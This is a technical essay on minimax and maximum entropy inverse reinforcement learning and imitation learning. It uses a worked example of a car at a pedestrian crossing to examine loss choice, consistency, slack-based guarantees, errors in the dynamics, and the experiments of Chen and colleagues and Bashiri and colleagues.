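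This model follows from the game by Theorem 1 of Bashiri and colleagues. The learner chooses a distribution over trajectories, the adversary chooses another that matches the measured feature expectation, and the learner incurs the log loss. This is the forecasting game again, with trajectories in place of speeds, so both players' distributions take the exponential form.

The proof lets both players choose any distribution over trajectories, which is realistic only if the outcome of every action is certain. On ice, a driver can choose to brake but not whether the car stops. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) used causal entropy to handle information that arrives step by step. Causal entropy adds up the entropy of the choice of action in each state and leaves out the randomness of the dynamics. Ziebart notes in his thesis of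 the same year, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, that the minimax interpretation still holds, because maximising causal entropy minimises the worst-case log loss of the predictions.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of the general game as Bashiri and colleagues define it, but designers cannot obtain it by entering log loss into the double oracle or the convex method. Both algorithms work only for losses that are linear in each player's probabilities, and log loss is not linear because it uses the logarithm of a probability.

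### An entropy for every loss

Grünwald and Dawid extend the idea to any loss L(x, a), where x is what happens and a is what the decision-maker does. The *generalised entropy* of a distribution P is

H_L(P) = min_a E_P[ L(X, a) ],

the expected loss that remains for someone who knows P and acts as well as possible. With log loss this is the ordinary entropy. Under broad conditions, the distribution in the constraint set with the highest generalised entropy is the worst case for the decision-maker, and at least one best response to it is a minimax choice.

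Each loss therefore has its own worst-case driver. Grünwald and Dawid work through a problem with three outcomes and a fixed mean for log loss, the Brier score and zero-one loss. The *Brier score* adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened (1 for the speed that occurred, 0 for the others). *Zero-one loss* is 1 for any wrong choice and 0 for the right one. The first three rows below use their formulas, with the outcomes relabelled as speeds. The last row uses the crossing's imitation loss.

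| Loss | Worst-case driver: stops, slow, fast | Highest generalised entropy | Minimax choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 | 1.30 bits | forecast these probabilities |
| Brier score | 0.083, 0.333, 0.583 | 0.54 | forecast these probabilities |
| Zero-one loss | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | go fast |
| Imitation loss | any q from 0.2 to 0.25 | 1.5 | stop |

Under zero-one loss, the worst-case driver never stops, because she is hardest to match when her most common speed is as infrequent as possible. Always going fast is then a minimax choice, though a car that goes slowly up to a third of the time does equally well in the worst case. Under the imitation loss, the car must stop. The recordings and the learner's pessimism are the same in both cases, so the designers' choice of loss decides whether the car stops or drives through at full speed.

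A best response to the worst-case driver may not be a minimax choice. Under the imitation loss, going slowly and stopping are both best responses to the driver with q = 0.2, but only stopping is minimax. Grünwald and Dawid warn that maximising the generalised entropy and then taking any best response can therefore give the wrong answer.

Bashiri and colleagues say that designers can use either player's policy once they have solved the game. The two policies coincide under log loss, but under the imitation loss the choice between them matters more than Bashiri and colleagues suggest. At q = 0.2, a car that copied the worst-case driver would have an expected loss of 1.85 against her, compared with 1.5 for the minimax car.

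### Pessimistic about the wrong loss

Suppose the designers fit the maximum entropy model at the crossing and trust it. Under that model, going slowly has an expected loss of 1.08, lower than the alternatives, so the car goes slowly. If the driver actually stops on a quarter of her approaches, this car's expected loss is 1.75, compared with 1.5 for the minimax car.

The model is the safest possible forecast, but its guarantee covers only log loss, which is 1.30 bits whoever the driver is. The guarantee doesn't limit how much the car loses by acting on the forecast. The hardest value of q to forecast is 0.116, but the dangerous value for a car that goes slowly is 0.25.

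A car could also use the model as its policy, drawing a speed at each approach according to the three probabilities. Its expected loss is then 1.70 if the model is right and 1.875 in the worst case, higher than for a car that always goes slowly.

Oh's university lecture slides, *Robot Learning*, summarize the principle as one that "minimizes the worst-case error". This is correct only if the error is log loss. The choice of loss also matters in practice. In a simulated grid, Bashiri and colleagues got more accurate policies by training with the distance between two positions as the loss than with zero-one loss or random losses.

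### Maximum margin planning

Another family of methods does account for the designers' own loss. *Maximum margin planning*, which Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2006, searches for reward weights under which the demonstrated behaviour outscores every alternative by a margin that grows with the alternative's imitation loss. Behaviour very unlike the driver's therefore has to score much worse than hers. When the demonstrations are consistent, the game of Chen and colleagues behaves like maximum margin planning.

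The two differ when the demonstrations are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues object that maximum margin planning is not *Fisher consistent*, meaning that it may miss the best policy even with unlimited data and features rich enough to describe any policy. They point to a known flaw in how the method penalises failure to meet the margin, which appears even in single-step problems.

To see the flaw, take a driver who stops on 40 per cent of approaches, goes slowly on 30 and goes fast on 30, with a loss of 1 for any mismatch. The best single choice is to stop. Suppose the method gives stopping a score a points above the other two, with a between 0 and 1. An approach on which she stopped falls short of the required margin of 1 by 1 − a, and an approach on which she did something else falls short by 1 + a. The average shortfall is

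0.4 × (1 − a) + 0.6 × (1 + a) = 1 + 0.2a,

which is lowest at a = 0. The method gives all three actions the same score and cannot tell that stopping is best. More recordings don't help, because the 40 and 60 per cent are already exact. If she stopped more than half the time, the sum would favour a = 1 and the method would find the right action. The game has no such threshold. With features that rich, the constraint set contains only the driver's true policy, and the learner simply plays its best response.

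### Loops that nobody drives

Chen and colleagues raise a different objection to maximum entropy. Suppose a driver always goes from her house through a junction to her office. From the junction, she could also circle either of two blocks that look alike and return, as many times as she liked, but she never does.

The maximum entropy model has to give every possible route a weight, and the weights must have a finite sum before they can become probabilities. If the direct route costs C₀ and each circuit adds C₁ (a cost is a negative reward), a route with i circuits has weight exp(−C₀ − iC₁). There are 2^i such routes, because she has two blocks to choose from each time. The sum is

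Z = e^(−C₀) × Σᵢ (2e^(−C₁))^i,

with i running from 0 upwards without limit. It is finite only if C₁ > ln 2, or about 0.69. With ten blocks instead of two, C₁ would have to exceed ln 10, or about 2.3.

This condition comes from the map and doesn't depend on the driver's behaviour. But costs depend on features, and the streets around the blocks may have the same features as streets she uses, so the condition can also distort the estimated costs of her route. Chen and colleagues call this *cycle sensitivity*. They add that deleting an irrelevant loop from the map can drastically change the estimated reward, and that the extra constraints can increase the learner's loss even if no demonstration went near the loop.

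The sum is infinite only because the number of circuits is unlimited. The game of Chen and colleagues runs for a fixed number of steps, and a fixed horizon would also make the maximum entropy model's sum finite, but it would not fix the underlying problem. With at most ten circuits at a cost of 0.5 each, the direct route still gets a probability of only 3 per cent, because so many detours share the rest. In the game, a detour matters only if it is a best response for one of the players, and a hundred copies of a bad detour have no more effect than one.

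### The case for maximum entropy

People still use the method despite these objections. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the causal version the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. One reason is that users don't have to specify an imitation loss, and a bad choice of loss can do real damage, as the zero-one row of the table shows. Log loss is also the right choice for some purposes. For example, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues wanted to infer a driver's destination from the first part of her trip, and such a forecast should be accurate however it is used.

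The maximum entropy model also changes smoothly with the data. If the driver's measured mean speed rises from 1.59 to 1.61, her forecast probability of going fast rises from 0.675 to 0.689. The minimax car, under the crossing's imitation loss, switches from always stopping to always going fast, because going fast becomes the safer choice once the mean passes 1.6. That is an alarming amount of difference for a measurement error of 0.02 to make. (A car that plans against the maximum entropy forecast also switches abruptly at some mean speed, but one that uses the forecast as its policy doesn't.)

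A maximum entropy policy keeps the protection that comes from matching features, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues claim the same performance guarantees for it as for earlier methods. At the crossing, this protection covers a passenger who cares only about average speed, but not the imitation loss, which compares the car with the driver on each approach.

Chen and colleagues also object that the method needs a calculation over all policies, which takes a lot of computing time. This objection seems weaker for small problems. Oh's slides give a recursion that works backwards from later states to earlier ones, much like ordinary planning, but uses a smooth average over actions instead of the single best one.

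Recent work has strengthened the statistical case for entropy-based methods. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that fitting the weights in such a method is a convex problem when the reward is linear in the features. They also bound how much the fitted model's expected log loss exceeds that of the best model in its class. With n demonstrations, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank like 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations therefore cuts the bound to a quarter, instead of a half. The result holds even if no model in the class describes the demonstrator correctly.

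In that case, though, the learner converges to the best model in the class rather than to the demonstrator. If the driver at the crossing stops a quarter of the time and never goes slowly, a model that uses only her mean speed will lose 0.49 bits more than a forecaster who knows her true probabilities, however many approaches the equipment records. Only adding another feature, such as a count of her stops, would remove this difference.

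## What the guarantee says and when it holds

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about their game. One describes what the learner does when the features leave only the true demonstrator in the constraint set. The other bounds the learner's loss when other demonstrators also remain in the set. Both proofs take a few lines because the conclusions follow almost directly from the premises.

### When the features leave only one policy

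According to Theorem 1, the game is Fisher consistent for every loss that compares states and adds up over time steps. This means that, given the demonstrator's true policy π and features expressive enough to describe it, the learner finds a policy with the lowest possible expected loss.

1. The features are rich enough when π is the only policy that matches their true averages. The constraint set Ξ then contains π and nothing else.
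2. The adversary has to choose from Ξ, so it chooses π, whatever the learner does.
3. The inner maximum drops out of the game, which leaves

min_π̂ E[ Σₜ loss(Ŝₜ, Sₜ) | π, τ, π̂, τ̂ ],

where Sₜ is the real demonstrator's state at step t. This is the true expected loss, and the learner minimises it.

In a finite task, one feature for every combination of state, action and time step is enough. Each feature equals 1 if the demonstrator takes that action in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. The averages of these features are her state-action probabilities, and dividing them by the state probabilities gives her policy. Her policy is undetermined only in states she never reaches, which don't affect the loss. The 9-by-9 grid with 16 steps requires 5,184 of these features, whereas Chen and colleagues used seven features in their own grid experiments.

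At the simple crossing, unlimited recordings of the mean speed are not enough to choose the best action, because that also depends on how often the driver stops.

The theorem is more a minimum requirement than an argument for pessimism, because it applies when unlimited data and rich features leave nothing to be pessimistic about. Maximum margin planning does not meet this requirement, but a learner with no pessimism can, for instance by estimating how often the driver chooses each speed and then taking the action with the lowest expected loss.

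### The bound and its premise

Theorem 2 covers the case that designers face, where Ξ contains many policies. If the true policy π lies in Ξ with probability at least 1 − α, then the learner's expected loss against the true demonstrator exceeds the value of the game with probability at most α.

1. Fix the learner's minimax policy. The value of the game is its highest expected loss over all demonstrators in Ξ.
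2. If π is in Ξ, then π is one of the demonstrators over which the adversary took this maximum, so the loss against π can't be higher than the value.
3. The loss can therefore exceed the value only if π is outside Ξ, and this happens with probability at most α.

(The formula in the paper has "greater than or equal to" where the proof supports only "greater than". At the crossing, the car that always stops loses exactly 1.5 against every driver in the set, so equality is common.)

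The probability is over the recordings. A different week of driving would have produced different averages and a different constraint set, and the set would have contained the driver in at least a fraction 1 − α of such weeks. With α = 0.05, this does not mean that the car does well on 95 per cent of its trips.

The proof doesn't depend on how the designers built Ξ, how many recordings they had or what the loss measures, so the theorem is very general but can't by itself justify any particular guarantee. The set of all possible policies satisfies the premise with α = 0. At the crossing, the game over that set has a value of 1.6, so the designers can promise a loss of at most 1.6 before they record any approaches. If the set contains only the driver who never stops, the value falls to 0.5, but that bound is guaranteed only if the demonstrator is that driver. The same condition applies to *minimax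 risk classifiers*, which assign labels to cases while assuming the worst about the unknown distribution. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) states that the minimax value bounds the expected error when the uncertainty set includes the true distribution.

### Exact matching usually excludes the driver

The average of a finite sample almost never equals the true average, so the exact matching that Chen and colleagues require usually excludes the real demonstrator from Ξ.

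Suppose the driver goes slowly half the time and fast half the time, so her true mean speed is 1.5. Over 100 approaches, the recorded mean is exactly 1.5 only if she goes fast exactly 50 times, which has an 8 per cent probability. Over 1,000 approaches, the probability of an exact match is 2.5 per cent. More data bring the average closer to the true mean but make an exact match less likely. If her true mean were 1.503, no sample of 100 approaches could match it, because the average of 100 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.01.

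The premise of Theorem 2 then holds with probability 0.08 at best, so the theorem allows the bound to fail 92 per cent of the time. In this example the bound fails for nearly half of all sets of 100 recordings. For instance, if the recorded mean is 1.45, the car always stops and the game gives a bound of 1.45 on its loss, but the actual loss is 1.5.

Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, make a closely related criticism of earlier work on classification. Several methods considered only distributions in which the cases to be classified occur exactly as often as in the training sample. For a finite sample, this set doesn't include the true distribution. The minimax value is therefore not an upper bound on the error, and these methods generalise no better than ordinary minimisation of the average loss on the sample. Their list includes the classifier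 by Asif and colleagues (2015) on which Chen and colleagues modelled their algorithm.

### How much slack the recordings require

The remedy is to let each feature average miss its measured value by a margin, the *slack* ε:

| E[ Σₜ φᵢ(Šₜ) | π̌, τ ] − c̃ᵢ | ≤ εᵢ for every feature i.

Mazuelas and colleagues define their sets this way and take the slack from confidence intervals, so that the set contains the true distribution with a probability the user chooses. *Hoeffding's inequality* provides such an interval. For n independent observations of a quantity that always lies between a and b, it states that

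P( |sample average − true average| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −2nε² / (b − a)² ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for ε gives

ε = (b − a) √( ln(2/α) / 2n ).

At the crossing, speed lies between 0 and 2. With α = 0.05 and n = 100, the slack is 2 × √(3.69/200), or about 0.27. The constraint set now contains every driver with a mean speed between 1.23 and 1.77.

| Recorded approaches | Slack | Possible mean speeds | Guaranteed loss | Minimax car |
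|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 1.23 to 1.77 | 1.60 | stops 60% of the time, otherwise goes slowly |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 1.41 to 1.59 | 1.59 | always stops |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 1.47 to 1.53 | 1.53 | always stops |

Raising the guarantee from 1.5 to 1.6 makes it valid, but the hundred recordings contribute nothing to it. The designers could promise 1.6 without any recordings, and with certainty instead of 95 per cent confidence. The most damaging driver has a mean speed of 1.6, so the recordings can help only if they rule her out, which requires a slack below 0.1, or at least 738 approaches. The example is unfavourable because the measured mean happens to be close to the worst one. If the driver had averaged 1.0 over 100 approaches, a car that always stopped would have had a guarantee of 1.27.

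Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it assumes nothing about how much the speeds vary. For drivers with a mean of 1.5, the usual normal approximation gives a slack between 0.10 and 0.17 with 100 approaches, depending on the driver, but this approximation is not a guarantee. Sample averages typically miss the truth by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so halving the slack takes about four times as many recordings, whichever inequality is used.

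The guarantee depends on the approaches being independent as well as on there being 100 of them. If they come from ten trips, and the driver is either in a hurry or not for the whole of each trip, the designers have closer to ten observations than a hundred. Ten observations give a slack of 0.86. The designers also have to choose the features and the confidence level before they look at the results. If they try twenty constraint sets and keep the one with the lowest game value, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer applies to it.

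### Slack as a price on the weights

In the solution method, a vector of weights w forces the adversary to match the averages. Slack changes this calculation by one term. The program still minimises over w, but adds

Σᵢ εᵢ |wᵢ|

to the quantity it minimises. If the adversary's average for a feature is within the slack, using that feature's weight costs more than it gains, and the best weight is 0. If the average is further off, the weight forces the adversary back to the margin, just as it forced an exact match before.

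At the crossing, for weights between −1 and 0, the quantity to minimise works out as

1.6 + (ε − 0.1) |w|.

With a slack of 0.27, this quantity increases with |w|, so the program sets w to 0 and does not use the recordings. With a slack of 0.086, it decreases with |w|, so the program sets w to −1, which gives a value of 1.586. *Ising Models with Latent Conditional Gaussian Variables* (2019) derives a similar correspondence for maximum entropy. Relaxing the requirement to match the averages adds a penalty on the parameters to the companion problem, which is to fit those parameters by maximum likelihood.

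The squared penalty that Bashiri and colleagues put on the weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², gives the adversary no fixed margin. Instead, the adversary pays e²/2λ for missing the measured averages by a distance e. Bashiri and colleagues treat λ as a setting for the user to choose, and the value of the penalised game is not a bound on the true loss. A small correction makes it one. The true demonstrator is among the policies the adversary could have chosen, at a cost of e²/2λ, where e is now the distance between her true averages and the measured ones. The learner's expected loss against her is therefore at most

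value of the penalised game + e²/2λ.

With 1,000 approaches, e is at most 0.086 with 95 per cent confidence. If λ is also 0.086, the penalised value is 1.543 and the correction is 0.043, which add up to 1.586, the same as with a fixed margin. A different λ gives a valid but weaker bound.

The weights also determine how far the true loss can exceed the guarantee under exact matching. By the same reasoning, if the true averages miss the measured ones by eᵢ, the true loss exceeds the value of the exact game by at most Σᵢ |wᵢ| |eᵢ|. At the crossing the weight is −1, so an error of 0.05 in the mean adds at most 0.05. When the weights are small, the missing slack is therefore less serious than the failure rate of nearly one half suggests. Large weights mean that the guarantee depends on differences that the recordings may not have measured accurately. For classification, Mazuelas and colleagues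 also prove bounds for sets that do not contain the true distribution.

### What more features do to the slack

With k features, all k averages have to fall within their margins at once. If each may fail with probability α/k, the probability that any of them fails is at most α. The slack becomes

ε = (b − a) √( ln(2k/α) / 2n ).

The slack for each feature grows slowly with the number of features, k, because k appears only inside a logarithm. With 100 observations of features that range from 0 to 2, the slack is 0.27 for one feature, 0.35 for ten and 0.46 for a thousand. But the guarantee adds up the slacks of all the features, each multiplied by its weight, so a thousand features with sizeable weights can make the guaranteed loss useless.

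Long tasks need more slack, because each feature is added up over time. If every feature lies between 0 and 1 at each step, as Bashiri and colleagues assume, its total over 16 steps can be anything from 0 to 16. With seven features and 100 recorded journeys of that length, the slack on each total is about 2.7. The 1,600 steps can't be treated as 1,600 independent observations, because the demonstrator's position at each step depends on where she was before. Chen and colleagues also trained a learner to turn a camera at basketball games, using 33 features and 23 recorded sequences that averaged several hundred frames each. Even if the sequences were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would require a slack of about 40 per cent of each feature's range in both directions.

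The two theorems therefore favor different choices of features. Consistency requires features that can distinguish any two policies, such as the 5,184 for the small grid. With 100 journeys, each of those features has a slack of 0.25, but their values are probabilities that average about 0.003, so most of the constraints exclude very little. Reducing the slack to 0.003 would take more than 600,000 journeys. With a handful of well-chosen features, the slack is tolerable, but the learner can never identify the true policy among those that remain, however much data it has.

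Mazuelas and colleagues show that minimax classifiers can have both properties in the long run. With certain very rich families of features, the error converges to the lowest possible as the sample grows. But classification is a single-step task, and convergence in the limit gives little information about the error with 100 or 1,000 examples.

### What a valid bound leaves out

If the designers chose their slack well and the true driver is in the set, the bound limits the average difference between the car and the driver, as measured by a loss the designers wrote. It doesn't measure how well she drives. If she regularly speeds past waiting pedestrians, a car that does the same has a low imitation loss. Bashiri and colleagues claim that the game protects against noisy demonstrations, but the policy in Theorem 2 is the one that produced the recordings, noise included. In a highway simulation,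 they judged their learner against the optimal driver behind the noise, which is a sensible comparison but not one the theorem covers.

A loss can also leave out something that matters. The crossing's loss counts levels of speed and is the same whether or not somebody is in the road. The guarantee bounds only the average loss, so it allows rare disasters. An expected loss of at most 1.6 permits a loss of 8, the highest in the table, on one approach in five. Theorem 2 assumes that the loss compares the two players' states step by step. If the designers care about sequences, such as braking twice in quick succession, they have to include enough of the past in the description of the state.

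The guarantee covers only some new situations. It covers the parked van, because the constraint set contains drivers who stop beside it and drivers who don't. The car can keep its expected loss beside the van to at most 5/6, and that loss is weighted by how often vans appear. In a town where a van stands at 1 per cent of approaches, it adds at most 0.008 to the guaranteed loss, and in a town where vans stand at 30 per cent of them, it adds up to 0.25. Recordings from the first town give no guarantee for the second. The problem is worse if the state description omits something, such as cyclists. The program then treats a kerb with a cyclist as an empty kerb, and no driver in the constraint set distinguishes the two, although the real driver does.

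The bound also requires correct dynamics for both players. In the example with poor brakes, the car can guarantee only 1.55, but designers who assumed that the brakes always work would promise 1.5. An error in the demonstrator's dynamics can do more damage, because those dynamics determine which policies match the recordings, and an error may exclude the true policy however large the slack. In the camera task, Chen and colleagues used the recorded positions of the players instead of a model of how players move, which is understandable but is the same shortcut that Mazuelas and colleagues criticise in classification.

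### How wrong the dynamics can make an imitator

An error in the dynamics does little harm over a single step but can be ruinous over a long task, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. Their learner has recordings of an expert whose actions are continuous quantities, like a steering angle, but it doesn't know the dynamics and can't practise before it has to act. The setting is otherwise benign. The expert acts smoothly and without randomness, and the system is so stable that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast.

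Even so, in some problems of this type, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps. Up to constants and a ceiling, the factor in the theorem is 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, which is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result holds for any method of learning from the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning, and even if the learner knows the cost function by which it will be judged.

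The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert who keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which pair is real. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. Any smooth policy that resembles the experts closely enough destabilises one of the systems, and small errors then compound.

The older bound of T²ε errors for cloning doesn't contradict this, because it starts from the rate at which the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator's. With continuous actions, that rate can be 100 per cent even for a very good imitator, since a steering angle of 3.01 degrees counts as a different action from 3 degrees. Dividing the angles into a finite number of levels, as the game's algorithms require, doesn't remove the problem, because the rounding error can itself grow exponentially,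 as Simchowitz and colleagues point out.

Cloning avoids the exponential growth if the recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states. Imitators that commit to several actions at a time, or whose randomness varies with the state, can also avoid it in the paper's construction, and they did better than ordinary cloning in simulation. If the system itself is unstable, however, no learner that has only the recordings can avoid exponential growth.

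Chen and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known, while Simchowitz and colleagues stress that their result depends on the dynamics being unknown, so the two papers are consistent. A learner that knew the system could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable, though finding the best of these might take too much computing. Together, the papers show that "the designers know the dynamics" is a stronger assumption than it looks. If the designers were unsure which of the two systems they had, they could let the adversary choose the system as well. The bound would still hold, but the value of the game would be too high for the bound to be useful.

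### How fast the error can fall

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, tabulate the known results on how many demonstrations a learner needs. To come within ε of the expert's score, cloning needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations if the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and 1/ε² if the expert's choices vary. For an error of 0.01, that means a hundred demonstrations in the first case and ten thousand in the second, ignoring constant factors.

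Other imitation methods face this gap too. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) constructs problems in which any imitation algorithm needs at least on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations, where σ² is the variance of the expert's score, even if it can practise in the environment. Small finite tasks can be easier. Zhou and colleagues cite a method that needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations for these tasks, even when the expert's choices vary. However, its guarantee covers only the error averaged over all the recordings the expert might have produced, so a designer with one set of recordings can't rely on it.

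The faster 1/n rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove for entropy-based inverse reinforcement learning is consistent with a slack that shrinks only like 1/√n. Their rate applies to the excess log loss and to the squared error in the reward weights, and a squared error proportional to 1/n means an error proportional to 1/√n, the same rate as the slack. They also prove that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate. This lower bound matches their own result, up to logarithmic factors, if the dynamics are deterministic and some reward in the model explains the expert. For stochastic dynamics, they leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

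Zhou and colleagues go further and obtain a 1/ε rate in both demonstrations and practice runs for experts whose choices vary, without knowing the dynamics. The adversary in their game chooses a reward that separates the learner from the expert, and incurs a quadratic penalty for large rewards. The learner is penalised for straying from a reference policy. They attribute the fast rate to these penalties and note that it applies to the penalised objective, so it doesn't contradict the lower limits for ordinary imitation.

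The crossing shows how a fixed penalty can have this effect. In the penalised game of Bashiri and colleagues with λ = 1, the correction e²/2λ contains the square of the statistical error, so it falls in proportion to 1/n, from 0.037 with 100 approaches to 0.0037 with 1,000. But the value of the game stays at 1.595 however many approaches the equipment records, while the value of a game whose slack shrinks with the data tends to 1.5.

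## What the experiments with the game show

The tests of the game's accuracy come from two papers, by Chen and colleagues (2016) and Bashiri and colleagues (2021). The evidence is early and comes from small problems with a finite number of states and actions. The game generally did better than the methods it was compared with, but the experiments don't show how much of the advantage came from pessimism.

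### Navigation on a grid

Chen and colleagues first simulated a robot that crosses a 9-by-9 grid from a random cell to a random target. Every cell has a cost, and the demonstrator plans the lowest-cost way to reach the target within a fixed number of steps. The cost is a weighted sum of seven features plus a random amount that no feature measures, so no choice of weights fully explains what the demonstrator does. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the robot to a random neighbouring cell. They used half of the 200 simulated trajectories for training and half for testing.

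The imitation loss at each step was the straight-line distance between the learner's cell and the demonstrator's, divided by the largest possible distance. The only other method tested was maximum margin planning, which used the same distance to set its margins, so the comparison gave neither method more information about the evaluation measure.

The game had the lower average loss in every setting. Chen and colleagues varied the reliability of the moves, the size of the unmeasured cost, the number of trajectories and the size of the grid, from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15. They also ran two tests in which the learner was less able to move than the demonstrator. In one, the demonstrator's moves always succeeded, while the learner's succeeded with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. In the other, 20 to 60 obstacles blocked the learner but not the demonstrator.

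On the standard grid, both methods had losses between about 2 and 6 over about 16 steps. This means the learner was, on average, roughly one and a half to four cells away from the demonstrator. Some of that distance is unavoidable because the two robots slip randomly and independently.

More trajectories hardly reduced the loss. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that methods which infer the demonstrator's costs learn efficiently. Another possible reason is that the trajectories affect the game only through the feature averages, so adding more does almost nothing once those averages are fairly accurate. Adding features instead of trajectories would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

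It is also unclear whether pessimism produced the advantage. Maximum margin planning estimates the costs and then looks for a low-cost route, whereas the learner in the game plans to stay close to an estimated demonstrator. A learner could do that without pessimism, for instance by fitting a maximum entropy model of the demonstrator and minimising the expected distance from it. Chen and colleagues criticise maximum entropy in the paper but did not test such a learner or any other maximum entropy method.

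### A camera at basketball games

In the second experiment, the demonstrator was a human expert who turned a camera left and right to follow high-school basketball games. The 46 recorded sequences averaged 376 frames at 60 frames per second, or about six seconds each. Chen and colleagues trained on the first 23, less than two and a half minutes of footage, and tested on the other 23. They rounded the camera's angle to one of 61 values between −30 and 30 degrees and its turning speed to one of five, which gives 305 states. For each frame, 14 numbers described where the players were on the court.

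Three of the competing methods were linear regressions. The first computed the angle directly from the 14 numbers, the second moved each prediction to the nearest angle the camera could reach, and the third also used the camera's previous position. The fourth method was maximum margin planning. Chen and colleagues ran this method and the game with and without the operator's starting position.

The first two regressions jumped about as the players moved. The third began well but drifted away from the operator as its errors compounded, a problem that also affects behavioural cloning. Maximum margin planning had average errors too large to fit on the plots. The game produced much smoother movement than the first two regressions, and its squared and absolute errors were significantly lower than the regressions' errors.

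This test is the most persuasive because a real person gave the demonstrations. However, the regressions predict one frame at a time, while the game plans a whole sequence that the camera can carry out. Such planning would make the movement smoother even without pessimism. Maximum margin planning also plans ahead, so its failure shows that planning alone was not enough, but it doesn't show which of the method's other differences from the game caused the failure. The test set is small, with 23 short sequences from one operator.

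### Which loss to train with

Bashiri and colleagues returned to the grid to find out how much the designers' choice of loss matters. They trained policies with four losses:

- the distance between the two players' positions
- a zero-one loss for any mismatch in state or action
- an action loss, which counts a mismatch only when the players act differently in the same state
- a table of random numbers

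The experiments used between 2 and 64 demonstrations, with results averaged over eight repetitions. The policies trained with distance chose the wrong action least often.

If the learner goes where the demonstrator rarely goes, the two are seldom in the same state, so the action loss stays low however badly the learner acts. Distance penalises the learner for straying from the demonstrator. This difference can explain the result, which is surprising at first because the action loss seems closer to what the test measured. Bashiri and colleagues describe the loss function as a way to build in knowledge of the task, and the experiment supports them. It also shows that designers can't choose a loss just because its name best matches their goal.

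### A simulated highway

In their largest test, Bashiri and colleagues simulated a car driving on a three-lane highway at up to four times the speed of the traffic. The features were the car's speed, its lane, and the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead and behind in each lane. The true reward was not a linear function of these features. The demonstrations came from a maximum entropy policy, so they resembled those of a competent but inconsistent driver.

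Bashiri and colleagues compared the game with maximum margin planning, a feature-matching algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, and LEARCH, a method that Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell published in 2009. They tested each method on the highway it had trained on and on four new, randomly generated ones. They measured how often its actions differed from the optimal driver's and how much less reward it collected. By both measures, the game did very well on the old and new highways. Maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm got worse with more demonstrations, which Bashiri and colleagues attribute to the demonstrator's mistakes becoming more apparent. They report no such decline for LEARCH.

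More data can hurt maximum margin planning, as the crossing example shows. The driver there stops on 40 per cent of approaches, goes slowly on 30 per cent and goes fast on 30 per cent. The method picks an action if it makes up more than half of the recordings, and otherwise scores all three equally and chooses at random. With three recordings, stopping has a majority with probability 0.35. Each action appears once with probability 0.22, and the random choice is then right a third of the time. The method therefore picks stopping, the right answer, with probability 0.42. With unlimited recordings no action has a majority, and that probability falls to one third. A method that picked the most frequent action would become almost certain to pick stopping as the number of recordings grew.

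The highway result is weaker evidence for the game than it looks, because the game's guarantee doesn't cover the policy that Bashiri and colleagues tested. To treat the other methods fairly, they took the game's learned weights as a reward and tested the best deterministic policy for it, rather than the minimax policy.

The highway experiment also used a random loss in training. The adversary therefore maximised a number unrelated to driving, and the learner guarded against outcomes that didn't matter. The test suggests that the method copes well with noisy demonstrations, but it can't show the benefit of preparing for the worst under a meaningful loss. Distance worked better than random losses on the grid, so a loss related to driving might have worked better on the highway too.

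Bashiri and colleagues also left out maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the obvious choice for demonstrations from a maximum entropy policy. Viano and colleagues compared their robust learner with the standard causal version of that method in the same year, but they were testing how well the learners handled changed dynamics.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

The experiments in both papers measured average performance with the kind of demonstrator that had produced the recordings. The theory limits the loss against every demonstrator in the constraint set, so the measured average neither confirms nor refutes that limit.

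Experiments could check whether the real demonstrator is usually in the set, for example by repeating the training many times with fresh recordings and counting how often the loss on new data exceeds the value of the game. Neither paper reports such a count. It would be especially informative for Chen and colleagues' method, because matching the averages exactly usually excludes the real demonstrator.

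Another useful test would use several demonstrators who have the same measured averages but differ in other ways. At the simple crossing, it would include both the driver who never stops and the one who stops on a quarter of her approaches, because pessimism would look wasteful if tested only with the first and wise if tested only with the second.

No later paper seems to have tested the game in this way. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a game in which an adversary chooses both the expert's policy and the dynamics. But in that game the learner chooses a whole learning algorithm before any recordings exist, so the adversary can choose any expert in the class under study. They use the game to define the smallest error that any algorithm can guarantee, and do not train a learner with it.

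### Worst cases over dynamics and disturbances

Recent experiments with robust imitation use harder control problems, but the worst case in them concerns the learner's surroundings. In the method of Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, the adversary chooses the dynamics T from a set around the original ones, and the expert's policy π_D stays fixed:

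min_π max_T E[ L( π(·|s), π_D(·|s) ) ].

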